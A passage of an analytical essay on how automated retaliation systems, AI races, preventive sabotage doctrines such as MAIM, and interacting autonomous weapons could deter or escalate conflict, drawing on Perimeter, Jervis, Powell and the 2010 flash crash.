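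Perimeter would not have launched in response to the 1983 alarm, because it was designed to launch only after detecting explosions, and there were none. The Russian system in the Estonia scenario is more dangerous in this respect, since it would launch on an early-warning report alone, the type of evidence that was wrong in 1983. Retaliation after an explosion needs less speed and can rest on better evidence. A threat to launch as soon as NATO aircraft appear is more useful for blackmail, but it leaves no time to discover a mistake.

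### Why a rival might not believe it

A machine deters only those who know about it. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a rogue American general sends his bombers to attack before the Soviets have announced their doomsday device. The Soviet government also kept its real system, Perimeter, a secret, and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The secrecy suggests that Perimeter was meant mainly to reassure Soviet leaders that someone would avenge them, and only secondarily to deter the Americans.

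If a government announces such a machine, its rival may suspect that an off switch remains, because leaders dislike giving up control over anything important, especially nuclear weapons. The government could demonstrate the system or stake its reputation on a public statement, and foreign spies might confirm that the system exists. But the government could hardly let the rival inspect the software, because an inspection might reveal a weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz think the announcement would be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts his own army, or from a desperate government that is losing a war.

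The threat can work even if the rival doubts that the machine is real. In the earlier example, the attacker will hold back if it sees as little as a 1 in 11 chance that the machine is real, because that raises the overall chance of punishment to 10 percent. If a successful attack were worth 40 instead of 10, the attacker would hold back only if it saw at least about a 47 percent chance. Doubt about the machine therefore weakens deterrence more when the prize is large.

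The low figure for small prizes also makes bluffing tempting. A government that only pretends to have an automatic system gets some of the deterrence without the risk of false launches. Rivals can work this out, so they will discount such claims, including true ones. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a government caught lying to have more trouble being believed the next time, while truthful threats might make later ones more believable.

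Leaders may also be less afraid of accidents than brinkmanship requires. Johnson notes that people commonly overestimate how well they can control events and tend to see an adversary as more centralised and disciplined than it is. A leader with both biases would underestimate the chance that a rival's machine might go off by itself. The MPs thought automation added hardly any risk of an accident, which fits this explanation, but they may simply have assumed that Russia would test the system thoroughly.

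A fixed rule also shows a rival how far it can safely go. In the Estonia scenario, only missiles and strike aircraft would set off the Russian system, so NATO could try sending ground troops, and Putin would have to rely on ordinary threats to keep them out. He could program the machine to respond to more kinds of action, but then more kinds of error could trigger it.

### Two machines facing each other

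In Schelling's game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only if the other driver can still swerve. Payne imagines both sides switching on military AI systems that can escalate a confrontation by themselves. The systems wouldn't necessarily escalate until they had destroyed everything, but it isn't clear when either would give way, because neither feels fear. He adds that threats have no effect on a fully automatic system, whatever its owner wants, so an owner who uses one to deter a rival also loses the ability to respond to the rival's threats.

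The risk of a false launch also grows when both sides have machines. Suppose two governments each have a machine with a 2 percent chance of a false launch. By the simpler calculation, each machine is worth having, because its risk is below 3.5 percent. But with both machines on, the chance of at least one false launch is almost 4 percent, and each country loses 100 if either machine launches by mistake. Each government gains 3.5 from the attacks its own machine prevents and loses about 4 from false launches, so both would be better off with no machines. Yet neither gains by switching off alone, because it would give up the 3.5 and remove only half the risk. This is the same kind of prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe.

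This arithmetic treats the two machines as independent, which is probably optimistic, because a false launch by one would cause real explosions and the other would respond to them as designed.

### Could a little automation calm a crisis?

The best argument for Perimeter is that it gave leaders a reason to wait. Leaders who expect a first strike to kill them have only minutes to decide whether to act on a warning that might be false. If they know that retaliation will follow even after their deaths, they can wait to see whether the missiles are real.

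*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) explains why the waiting matters. One side may attack because it fears being attacked. The other side knows this and becomes more likely to attack first, so a small initial danger grows as each allows for the other's fear. Assured retaliation interrupts this process because neither side could escape punishment by attacking first. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles give leaders even less time to decide, which strengthens the argument for automating retaliation. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for the United States to build its own dead hand.

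Johnson adds that a crisis depending on a device outside either leader's control is less of a test of wills, so a leader might lose less face by stepping back from it.

To make a threat more credible, the machine needs only a narrow rule, such as Perimeter's requirement of both an explosion and a dead communications link. Two conditions protect well against error if they fail independently, but one event could produce both. A terrorist's nuclear bomb in the capital would cause an explosion and cut the link, and the machine would pass on the authority to launch against a country that had done nothing. An outsider who wanted to start a war between two nuclear states could also try to fake both conditions by hacking the sensors.

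How newer AI reaches a decision is harder to trace than Perimeter's simple rules, and engineers have almost no real data on nuclear war to train it on. AI might still help people check warnings more accurately, which would reduce false alarms without giving a computer authority to launch.

To give leaders more time, Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend that nuclear states make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Missile submarines are the obvious example, because an enemy can't count on finding them. Britain also handles the possible death of its leaders without a computer. Each prime minister writes sealed letters to the submarine commanders with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government, and a commander at sea has time to confirm that the government is gone.

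A country whose few missiles sit at known sites can't easily do this. It has the most to fear from a first strike, and so the best reason to automate its retaliation, but it probably also has fewer and poorer sensors for telling an attack from a false alarm.

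## When does more capability provoke a rival instead of deterring it?

A country that automates its retaliation hopes to deter rivals, but they may respond by arming, or by attacking before the system is ready. Any large gain in capability can deter rivals or provoke them, and the government making it often can't predict which.

### Munich and July 1914

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of how conflicts start. In the first, the deterrence model, an aggressive state looks for weakness and takes each concession as an invitation to demand more. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Within six months his troops were in Prague.

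In the second picture, the spiral model, neither state wants to attack, but each arms because it can't be sure of the other's intentions. In July 1914 Russia mobilised partly out of fear of Austria and Germany. Germany's war plan depended on beating France before the Russians were ready, so its generals felt unable to wait and see what Russia intended. Jervis noticed that governments often make such spirals, which are examples of the security dilemma, worse by assuming that a rival knows their weapons are for defence. When the rival arms in response, they conclude that it must have hostile plans.

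Aggressive and frightened rivals call for opposite policies. Firmness may stop an aggressor like Hitler but will frighten a state that is merely nervous, while a concession may calm the nervous state but tempt the aggressor. A rival's build-up doesn't show which kind it is, because both kinds would answer new weapons with their own. Its behaviour after a small concession, or when it has a safe chance to take advantage, is more informative.

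People who want the United States to race ahead in AI mostly have the first picture in mind. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they worry about the second picture, in which American haste persuades China to start racing.

### Shields that help an attacker

In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a wall costs much less than the guns needed to break it, two neighbours can both be safe. The second is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and its neighbour will notice. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look the same.

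The Phalanx gun protects one ship at short range and can't seize territory, so a navy that puts it in automatic mode gives its neighbours little reason to buy more missiles, although they may worry that it could shoot down one of their airliners.

Missile defence for a whole country is much more alarming. Suppose two states have 100 nuclear missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 20. If its rival fires all 100, 80 get through and the shield hardly matters. But if the shield's owner strikes first and leaves its rival with 15 missiles, the shield can stop them all. The shield is therefore most useful if its owner strikes first, whatever the owner intends, and the rival's natural response is to build more missiles.

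AI could worsen this problem by helping missile defences tell warheads from decoys and by finding submarines and mobile launchers that a first strike would otherwise miss. Extra warheads and decoys have usually been cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, which favours the attacker. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would frustrate even superintelligent AI. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to launch.

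AI agents that work on computer networks are harder to classify as defensive or offensive, because finding flaws is useful for both repair and attack. Spying on a rival's network and sabotaging it also require much the same access. In February 2024, American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state, known as Volt Typhoon, had established lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States. China denied involvement. If the agencies were right, the hackers could have been gathering information or preparing to cut off the power, and the Americans had to plan for sabotage.

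It is unclear whether AI will favour attack or defence in cyberspace. Hacking tools make a poor deterrent, because a state that reveals exactly what it can do also shows its rival what to repair. Secret access can encourage war, because one side may enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised, so both sides expect to win.

AI that speeds up AI research comes closest to Jervis's worst case. It isn't a weapon, and the data centre that runs it may also serve chatbots and drug companies. A rival can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. If a small lead in research quickly produced a large one, each side would gain by moving first, much as it does when attackers have the advantage. If spies and published papers kept eroding leads, a rival could safely wait.

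### What governments have said and done

Missile defence is the clearest public case of a country blaming a rival's defensive system for its own weapons. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In May 2025, the day after President Trump set out plans for a national missile shield called Golden Dome, China's foreign ministry said the project would increase the risk of an arms race in space. But Russia may have wanted its new weapons anyway, and blaming Washington made them easier to justify.

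American leaders have reacted publicly to Chinese AI as well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones, reportedly at a much lower cost, and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. The model may have strengthened his preference for looser rules, but he already held it, having revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety a week before that remark. His June 2026 memorandum cites competitors' autonomous systems as a reason to hurry but names no particular system.

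In July 2017, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many Western writers treat the defeats as a cause of the plan. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the timing, and a national plan takes a long time to prepare and has many authors.

China's response to American restrictions is easier to trace. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chip technology, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. The American controls were partly meant to slow Chinese military AI, and both countries justified their restrictions on security grounds. But China was responding to the loss of chips, not to what an American model could do. None of these cases shows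 a state changing its forces because a rival deployed a particular AI system.

### A promise the stronger state can't make

A rival can respond more drastically by attacking before the gap widens. In 1995 Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself. Each can expect 40 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40.

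A deal to avoid war may fail if one state is growing stronger. The rising state can promise to respect the deal, but in a few years it will be able to demand more, and no court can enforce the promise. The other state may prefer to fight now while its chances are good. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In 2006 Robert Powell set out a general condition under which it arises, even when both states know everything about each other's strength.

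In simplified notation, two states share 1 unit of value each year, and each counts next year's value at a fraction δ of this year's. The value of the whole future, B, is 1/(1 − δ). D and R are what the declining and rising states could expect from fighting now, and R′ is what the rising state could expect from fighting next year.

The best peace the declining state can hope for gives it everything this year. From next year, it gets whatever the rising state couldn't take by force. This is worth 1 + δ(B − R′), which equals B − δR′. The declining state attacks if D is larger. Subtracting R from both sides of that inequality and rearranging gives Powell's condition:

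δR′ − R > B − (D + R)

War comes when a rising state's power grows so fast that what would be saved by avoiding war now cannot compensate for the shift.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so B is 10, and a war would destroy a fifth of that, or 2, leaving 8 for the winner. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning now, so R is 3.2 and D is 4.8. If its chance will be 60 percent next year, R′ is 4.8, and its power grows by 0.9 × 4.8 − 3.2, or about 1.1. That is less than the 2 a war would destroy, so the states can make a deal. If its chance will be 90 percent, R′ is 7.2 and its power grows by about 3.3. The declining state attacks, because even the best peace is worth only about 3.5 to it, compared with 4.8 from fighting.

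Nuclear weapons change the result. If war would destroy 60 percent of everything, it would destroy 6 and leave only 4 to win, so R is 1.6 and D is 2.4. Even if the rising state were certain to win next year, its power would grow by only 2, which is less than the 6 a war would destroy, so the declining state would wait.

Suppose that next year the rising state will have AI that lets it disarm its rival with almost no damage to itself. It could take nearly everything, so R′ is about 10. Its power grows by 7.4, more than 6. Peace is then worth at most 1 to the declining state and fighting is worth 2.4, so the declining state attacks despite the terrible cost.

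The case for a preventive attack on AI depends heavily on whether the attacker thinks AI will make its own nuclear retaliation useless. If it expects enough of its missiles to survive, it can tolerate falling behind in AI. Better protection for a rival's submarines might therefore reduce its fear of American AI more than any American promise would.

### Why war is still unlikely

States that feared a decisive shift in power have sometimes started preventive wars. More recently, Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons, which suggests a limit on when states will attack a rival's nuclear programme. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964 but decided not to.

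Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but may lead them to neglect other dangers. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

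Patell and Guest's rule is that a threatened state should attack if the chance that its rival will turn on it is greater than the loss from attacking divided by the loss from domination. Suppose the state would lose 100 if it were dominated. If attacking would lead to a war in which it lost 80, it should attack only if the chance is above 80 percent. If it would lose only 5 by using secret sabotage, a chance above 5 percent is enough.

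That chance is the product of several uncertain estimates. Suppose the threatened state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that decisive AI is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the Americans would then abuse it. The overall chance is 15 percent. By the rule, the state should not start a war, but it should try sabotage. Sabotage that worked only half the time would be worth trying whenever the overall chance was above 10 percent.

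### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could be a source of stability. They expect any great power to act against a rival that tried to build superintelligence for itself alone. If every government expects others to sabotage such a project, it has little reason to start one. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

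A rival's attacks would escalate in steps. It might begin by secretly corrupting the software used to train a model, move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally enter wider hostilities. With each step, the rival would warn the other government that it has gone too far and give it a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that these threats are realistic because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is also lax, and other states could block the supply of chips for months or years. A threat of sabotage differs from a threat of nuclear retaliation because the saboteur acts before the project succeeds, and the threat may deter the project's owner even if the owner would never learn who had attacked.

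*Against racing to AGI* notes that MAIM would slow both sides, which is the opposite of what a race does. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and researchers at RAND, an American think tank, among those who consider it least likely.

### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development gives no equally clear signal. A developer might spread its work over many sites or hide a data centre underground. Even when a project is open, a foreign government may struggle to judge how dangerous its models are.

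Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is circular, because a state can't make the threat unless it can see when a rival crosses the line, and it needs inspections to see that. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies will watch rival AI projects anyway, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. That is true, but a doctrine of sabotage makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that overestimates a rival's project may attack it instead of just speeding up its own.

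Drawing the line is just as hard. The proposed line is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without people. But a company can automate its research in small steps, none of which would look worth a confrontation. Strategists call this salami slicing. Anthropic reworded its definition of automated research twice in 2026, even with full access to its models and staff. A foreign intelligence agency would have to apply a similar definition without that full access.

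Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate vagueness. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But vague lines work better for events that everyone notices, such as a blackout, than for the automation of research, which happens gradually and in private. MIRI would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering many chips in one place. A rival could monitor these more easily, but some of the benefits of AI would arrive later.

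### Is a delay enough?

The two sides also disagree about whether rivals would have time to respond. Abecassis worries that a recursion could finish before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that reaching superintelligence would take months to years, which would give rivals time to act. Both sides' estimates are speculative because nobody has seen a recursion.

Even an attack launched without delay may only slow an AI project, because engineers save copies of a model during training and can return to one made before the attack. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects without stopping them, though he calls this a limited sample.

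How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. If the leader needs 12 months to finish and its rival needs 18, the rival's sabotage has to cut the leader's speed by a third for the two to finish together. The leader will probably sabotage its rival too, so the rival would have to cut the leader's speed by more than a third. In a closer race, a much smaller cut could be enough for the rival to catch up.

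The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to stop a government from trying. Suppose a project costs 10 and would bring 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping it, the project still gains 10 on average. It would lose on average only if that chance were above 90 percent. Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the related point that a state loses no more through sabotage than it would by giving up the project itself.

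Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is useful even against a government determined to continue its project. The government would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which leaves less for research. It might also choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones.

A saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. A Chinese government that believed this might prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to an immediate risk of nuclear war. In the earlier calculation, an expected loss to the saboteur of 20 instead of 5 would be enough to rule out sabotage.

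### Locks that look like a threat

MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, which creates another security dilemma. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But OpenAI's framework requires protection against theft for its more dangerous models, and a bank or a hospital would want the same for its own systems. Security measures that keep out criminals could also convince Beijing that an American company was protecting an attempt to gain dominance.

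Being able to steal models may even reassure a rival. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which would help it keep up. Better security would end that reassurance. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone.

Wildeford and Delaney also describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States hides and protects its projects and promises massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They say this is "not obviously riskier" than MAIM without good coordination. It would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, but that chance would make a rival consider attacking early.

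*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is probably right that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI, because sabotage demands much less of them than war does. It is much less clear that this temptation would keep the peace. MAIM needs visible projects, an agreed line that projects must not cross, and confidence that sabotage would work, and for now governments have none of these.

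### What a promise of restraint would require

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its adversaries instead of threatening them, using measures that range from ordinary diplomacy to devices that don't yet exist. They don't estimate the costs of these measures, so the table lists the kind of cost but not the amount.

| Measure | Main cost to the United States | Why a rival might believe it | Why a rival might doubt it |
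|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Officials' time | Repeated contact gives fresh evidence of American aims | Promises are free, and aims can change |
| Respect for other states' sovereignty in the written rules for AI models | Research to make models obey | Everyone can read the rules | Engineers can retrain a model or hide another one |
| Chips that block certain AI abilities | Years of development and some lost research | Hardware is harder to alter than a policy | Ordinary research could still produce weapons |
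| Officials with a record of restraint | A narrower choice of candidates | Past conduct is hard to fake | Successors may differ, and power may change them |
| More say for Congress over first strikes | Less freedom for the president | A president who broke the law would face opponents at home | Exceptions and secrecy |
| Assets held by a third party | The assets, if the United States breaks its word | The loss doesn't depend on public opinion | The gains from domination may be larger |
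| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | Fewer military options and intrusive inspections | Such weapons couldn't start a war | The rest of the arsenal could |

The effect of the measure involving Congress would depend on its wording. A 2014 bill would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-directed first strike might involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon, so it could meet neither condition. Covert action is another gap, because a president can limit what most of Congress learns about it.

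Patell and Guest suggest AI chips as the assets the United States would put at risk. It would place a large number in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips have an advantage over money, which the United States could wait to get back before attacking. But powerful AI might help the United States recapture the chips unless the host destroyed them first.

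A weapon that fires only after an attack must be able to detect the attack. Its owner would have a motive to fake an attack so that the weapon could fire first, and an enemy would want to hide a real one so that it stayed locked. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile when it enters a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check because the missile only has to detect its own location. Nuclear weapons already carry locks against unauthorised use, which are a partial precedent.

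Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would automatically shut down important American systems, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar provision, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. With the shutdown mechanism, a false alarm would be disastrous, because an enemy who faked evidence of an American first strike could switch off American defences just before attacking.

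These measures might sway a rival that was unsure whether the United States would gain decisive AI and abuse it, but they would not satisfy one that was certain. In the earlier example, the chance of domination was 15 percent. If credible restraint lowered the chance of abuse from 50 to 15 percent, the chance of domination would fall to 4.5 percent, and even sabotage costing 5 would no longer be worthwhile. If AI offered a decisive advantage for only a few years, the restraint would have to last only until rivals caught up.

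Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this kind of reassurance because "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja ignore the possibility of deliberately building trust. Patell and Guest's argument is stronger, since a rival doesn't need complete trust to decide against an attack.

Steps meant to reassure a rival can also alarm it. Patell and Guest suggest limiting the secrecy of weapons programmes that use advanced AI, and revising Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. They warn that a rival might take either step as a sign that the United States already had something new to regulate.

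## How can automated systems escalate a conflict that nobody meant to escalate?

A government usually has months to discover that it has misread a rival's weapons policy, but two automated weapons that misread each other at sea may have only seconds, and could start a fight that neither government wanted. The theory of unintended escalation is much older than such weapons, and a large part of it concerns lines that people recognise and try not to cross.

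### Kahn's ladder

In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. At the bottom, governments quarrel and make threats. Large-scale conventional war is on the twelfth rung, the first small use of nuclear weapons is on the twenty-first, and at the top both sides fire everything they have. Kahn thought a government could skip rungs, stay on one for years or climb back down.

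Kahn also marked six thresholds where a conflict changes character, including the one between conventional and nuclear war. Strategists call such a line a firebreak, after the strips of land cleared to stop forest fires. It works if both sides can see it and each expects the other to stop there. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefield against the other. Schelling noted that two enemies can settle on using no gas without talking to each other, but they can't settle on using a little, because no particular amount stands out as the limit.

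To respect a firebreak, a machine has to detect the relevant fact, have information that the rival treats it as a line, and predict whether its own next action would cross that line. Some lines are easy to program, such as a border, which is a set of coordinates. Governments can also bar software from making decisions that would cross a line. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war.

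Limits that rivals observe only by habit are much harder for automated systems to follow than written ones. Suppose two navies near a disputed island tolerate the loss of each other's drones but would fight over dead sailors. A drone that meets an unlit ship at night has to tell whether anyone is on board, and nobody may have written down why this matters. These limits can also change. If a fisherman drowns after a collision, an approach that was routine the week before may look like an attack.

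In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre wrote that people can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but that even the most advanced AI of the time couldn't. Language models now interpret such instructions fairly well, although that doesn't show how they will choose in a simulated crisis. Their other point has held up better. Commanders can't foresee every situation, so a leader who sends autonomous systems into a crisis commits herself to actions that someone chose beforehand, whereas a sailor can ignore an order that no longer makes sense.

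### An ordinary operation in the wrong place

In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen described inadvertent escalation, in which an ordinary conventional operation threatens forces vital to the other side and can push the war towards nuclear use. NATO planned to hunt Soviet attack submarines in northern waters, partly to protect convoys crossing the Atlantic. The Soviet Union kept submarines with nuclear missiles in the same waters and relied on them for retaliation. NATO crews might have sunk some of the missile submarines by mistake. Moscow could then have concluded that a nuclear first strike was coming and that it had to use its remaining missiles or lose them.

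In a similar case during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the submarine's crew apparently never heard about it. The Americans didn't know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer talked him out of it.

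*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies this Cold War thinking to AI. Suppose an air force sends drones to find lorries carrying ammunition. Their software will probably record every large vehicle on the roads, including the mobile launchers that North Korea, China and Russia use for nuclear missiles. The rival then mistakes a raid on supplies for a search for its nuclear deterrent. Even a careful planner can't tell the drones to avoid launchers that the rival has hidden well. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported a warning from RAND researchers that even a modest improvement in combining data about missile locations could undermine a state's sense of security.

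### Ten exchanges

Automated systems can also escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. Suppose drone boats from two navies meet near the island. One boat's radar detects the other turning towards it. Its software compares the turn with stored patterns and classifies it as an aggressive approach. Following its rules, the boat responds, for example by switching on a targeting radar. The other boat detects the radar, and its software goes through the same steps.

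Suppose two navies' automated boats respond to each other's moves. If each response is 1.2 times the size of the move before it, the tenth response is about 6.2 times the size of the first move. If each response is 0.8 times the size of the move before it, the tenth is only about 0.11 times the size of the first, and the confrontation dies down. The conflict can escalate even if neither navy programs its boats to be aggressive. Each boat might try to match the other exactly but overestimate every move by 20 percent. With that error, a boat would have to respond with only two-thirds of what it thinks it has detected to bring the multiplier down to 0.8.

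One cautious side can be enough to keep a conflict from escalating. If one navy's boats respond to each action with 1.2 times its intensity and the other's respond with 0.8 times, each full exchange multiplies the intensity of the confrontation by 0.96, so it slowly fades. If the first navy's boats respond with 1.5 times the intensity instead, each exchange multiplies it by 1.2 and the confrontation grows.

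If each exchange takes two seconds, ten exchanges take 20 seconds. A supervisor who needs half a minute to understand her screen will find that the confrontation has grown more than fifteenfold. If people took ten minutes over each move, ten exchanges would last more than an hour and a half, long enough to telephone the other side.

Suppose that, on Kahn's ladder, destroying a drone has a size of 3 and sinking a crewed ship has a size of 5. With a multiplier of 1.2 per exchange, the boats destroy a drone on the seventh exchange and sink a ship on the ninth. A forced stop after three exchanges limits the rise to about 1.7, before anyone has destroyed anything. But the stop doesn't change the multiplier, so if the supervisor presses "continue" each time, the ninth exchange still sinks the ship.

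One navy could also cap its own boats' responses. If they need a person's approval to go above 2, the other side's boats, which still respond at 1.2 times the level they face, settle at 2.4 and neither side loses a drone. This works when the rival's boats are only reacting, but it won't stop a rival that has decided to attack.

Nobody knows the multiplier for any real pair of weapons, and it would change as each side updated its software. Leys compares the problem to the Go program AlphaGo, which developed strategies that baffled experts by playing against itself. Lessons from two old systems may not apply to their successors. Commanders also have a reason to keep their systems somewhat unpredictable, because a more adaptable weapon could easily beat a perfectly predictable one. A forced stop is attractive partly because it limits the damage even if engineers have misjudged how the two sides'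 systems will interact.

### Five seconds in Chicago

The best-documented case of competing programs reacting to each other in a loop is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written jointly by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the US futures market regulator.

A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell extremely quickly, bought many of the first contracts and then began reselling them to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In 14 seconds these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts,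 but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's program sold as if heavy trading meant the market could absorb more sales, when there were hardly any real buyers.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of every account trading these contracts that day and on the three days before. The fast traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as before it. Their programs were doing what they usually did in a market that was already nervous and, as far as the records show, hadn't malfunctioned. The fast traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

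At 2:45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no sales went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back. It had an interest in saying so, but the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short if big news were moving the market. Hardly anyone could have understood the crash in five seconds, so the pause probably helped by breaking the loop and letting buyers' orders collect.

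A pause in the futures market had stopped everyone at once and calmed trading. Pauses in the trading of individual shares, where each firm stopped on its own, had a worse effect. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, and their staff then had to decide whether to continue. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about, and a significant number withdrew. So few buyers were left that some shares briefly sold for a penny.

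### No exchange to stop a war

*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a circuit breaker for battlefields. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If that measure rose too fast, every autonomous weapon and decision-support system would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued. The paper concedes, as Scharre does, that war has no central authority to trip the breaker. An aggressor might also stay just below the threshold. The paper would accept some short-term defeats for the defender to avoid a wider war.

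A military circuit breaker may have greater drawbacks than its proponents suggest. A state planning an invasion could deliberately trip it just as the defender was about to respond. Both sides would also have to trust the same measure for triggering it, whereas everyone in a market can see the price. Markets recover partly because low prices attract buyers, but a weakened army attracts attackers. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but military losses such as a sunken ship can't be reversed.

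The crash is therefore good evidence that sensible programs can together cause a disaster, and some evidence that a brief stop can end it. It is little help in working out who would impose the stop in a war, but a government can build one into its own weapons. Directive 3000.09 limits how long and how widely an American autonomous weapon may attack, but not how many times it may respond to a rival's moves.

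If a weapon had to stop for permission after three responses, an enemy who knew this could make three feints and then attack while it waited. The stop should therefore block stronger responses but leave close-in defence running. A Phalanx gun, for example, could keep shooting down missiles while a person decided whether to attack the ship that launched them. This division is harder to make for a weapon whose best defence is to destroy the launcher.

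The person who can restart the system also needs time and some information from outside the system. The researchers who proposed the circuit breaker warn that hurried commanders may simply accept a computer's advice, in which case their approval only delays the escalation. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China unintentionally enter a limited nuclear exchange although neither has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

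### A war game around the Senkaku Islands

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a war game in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, has published an account of the moves.

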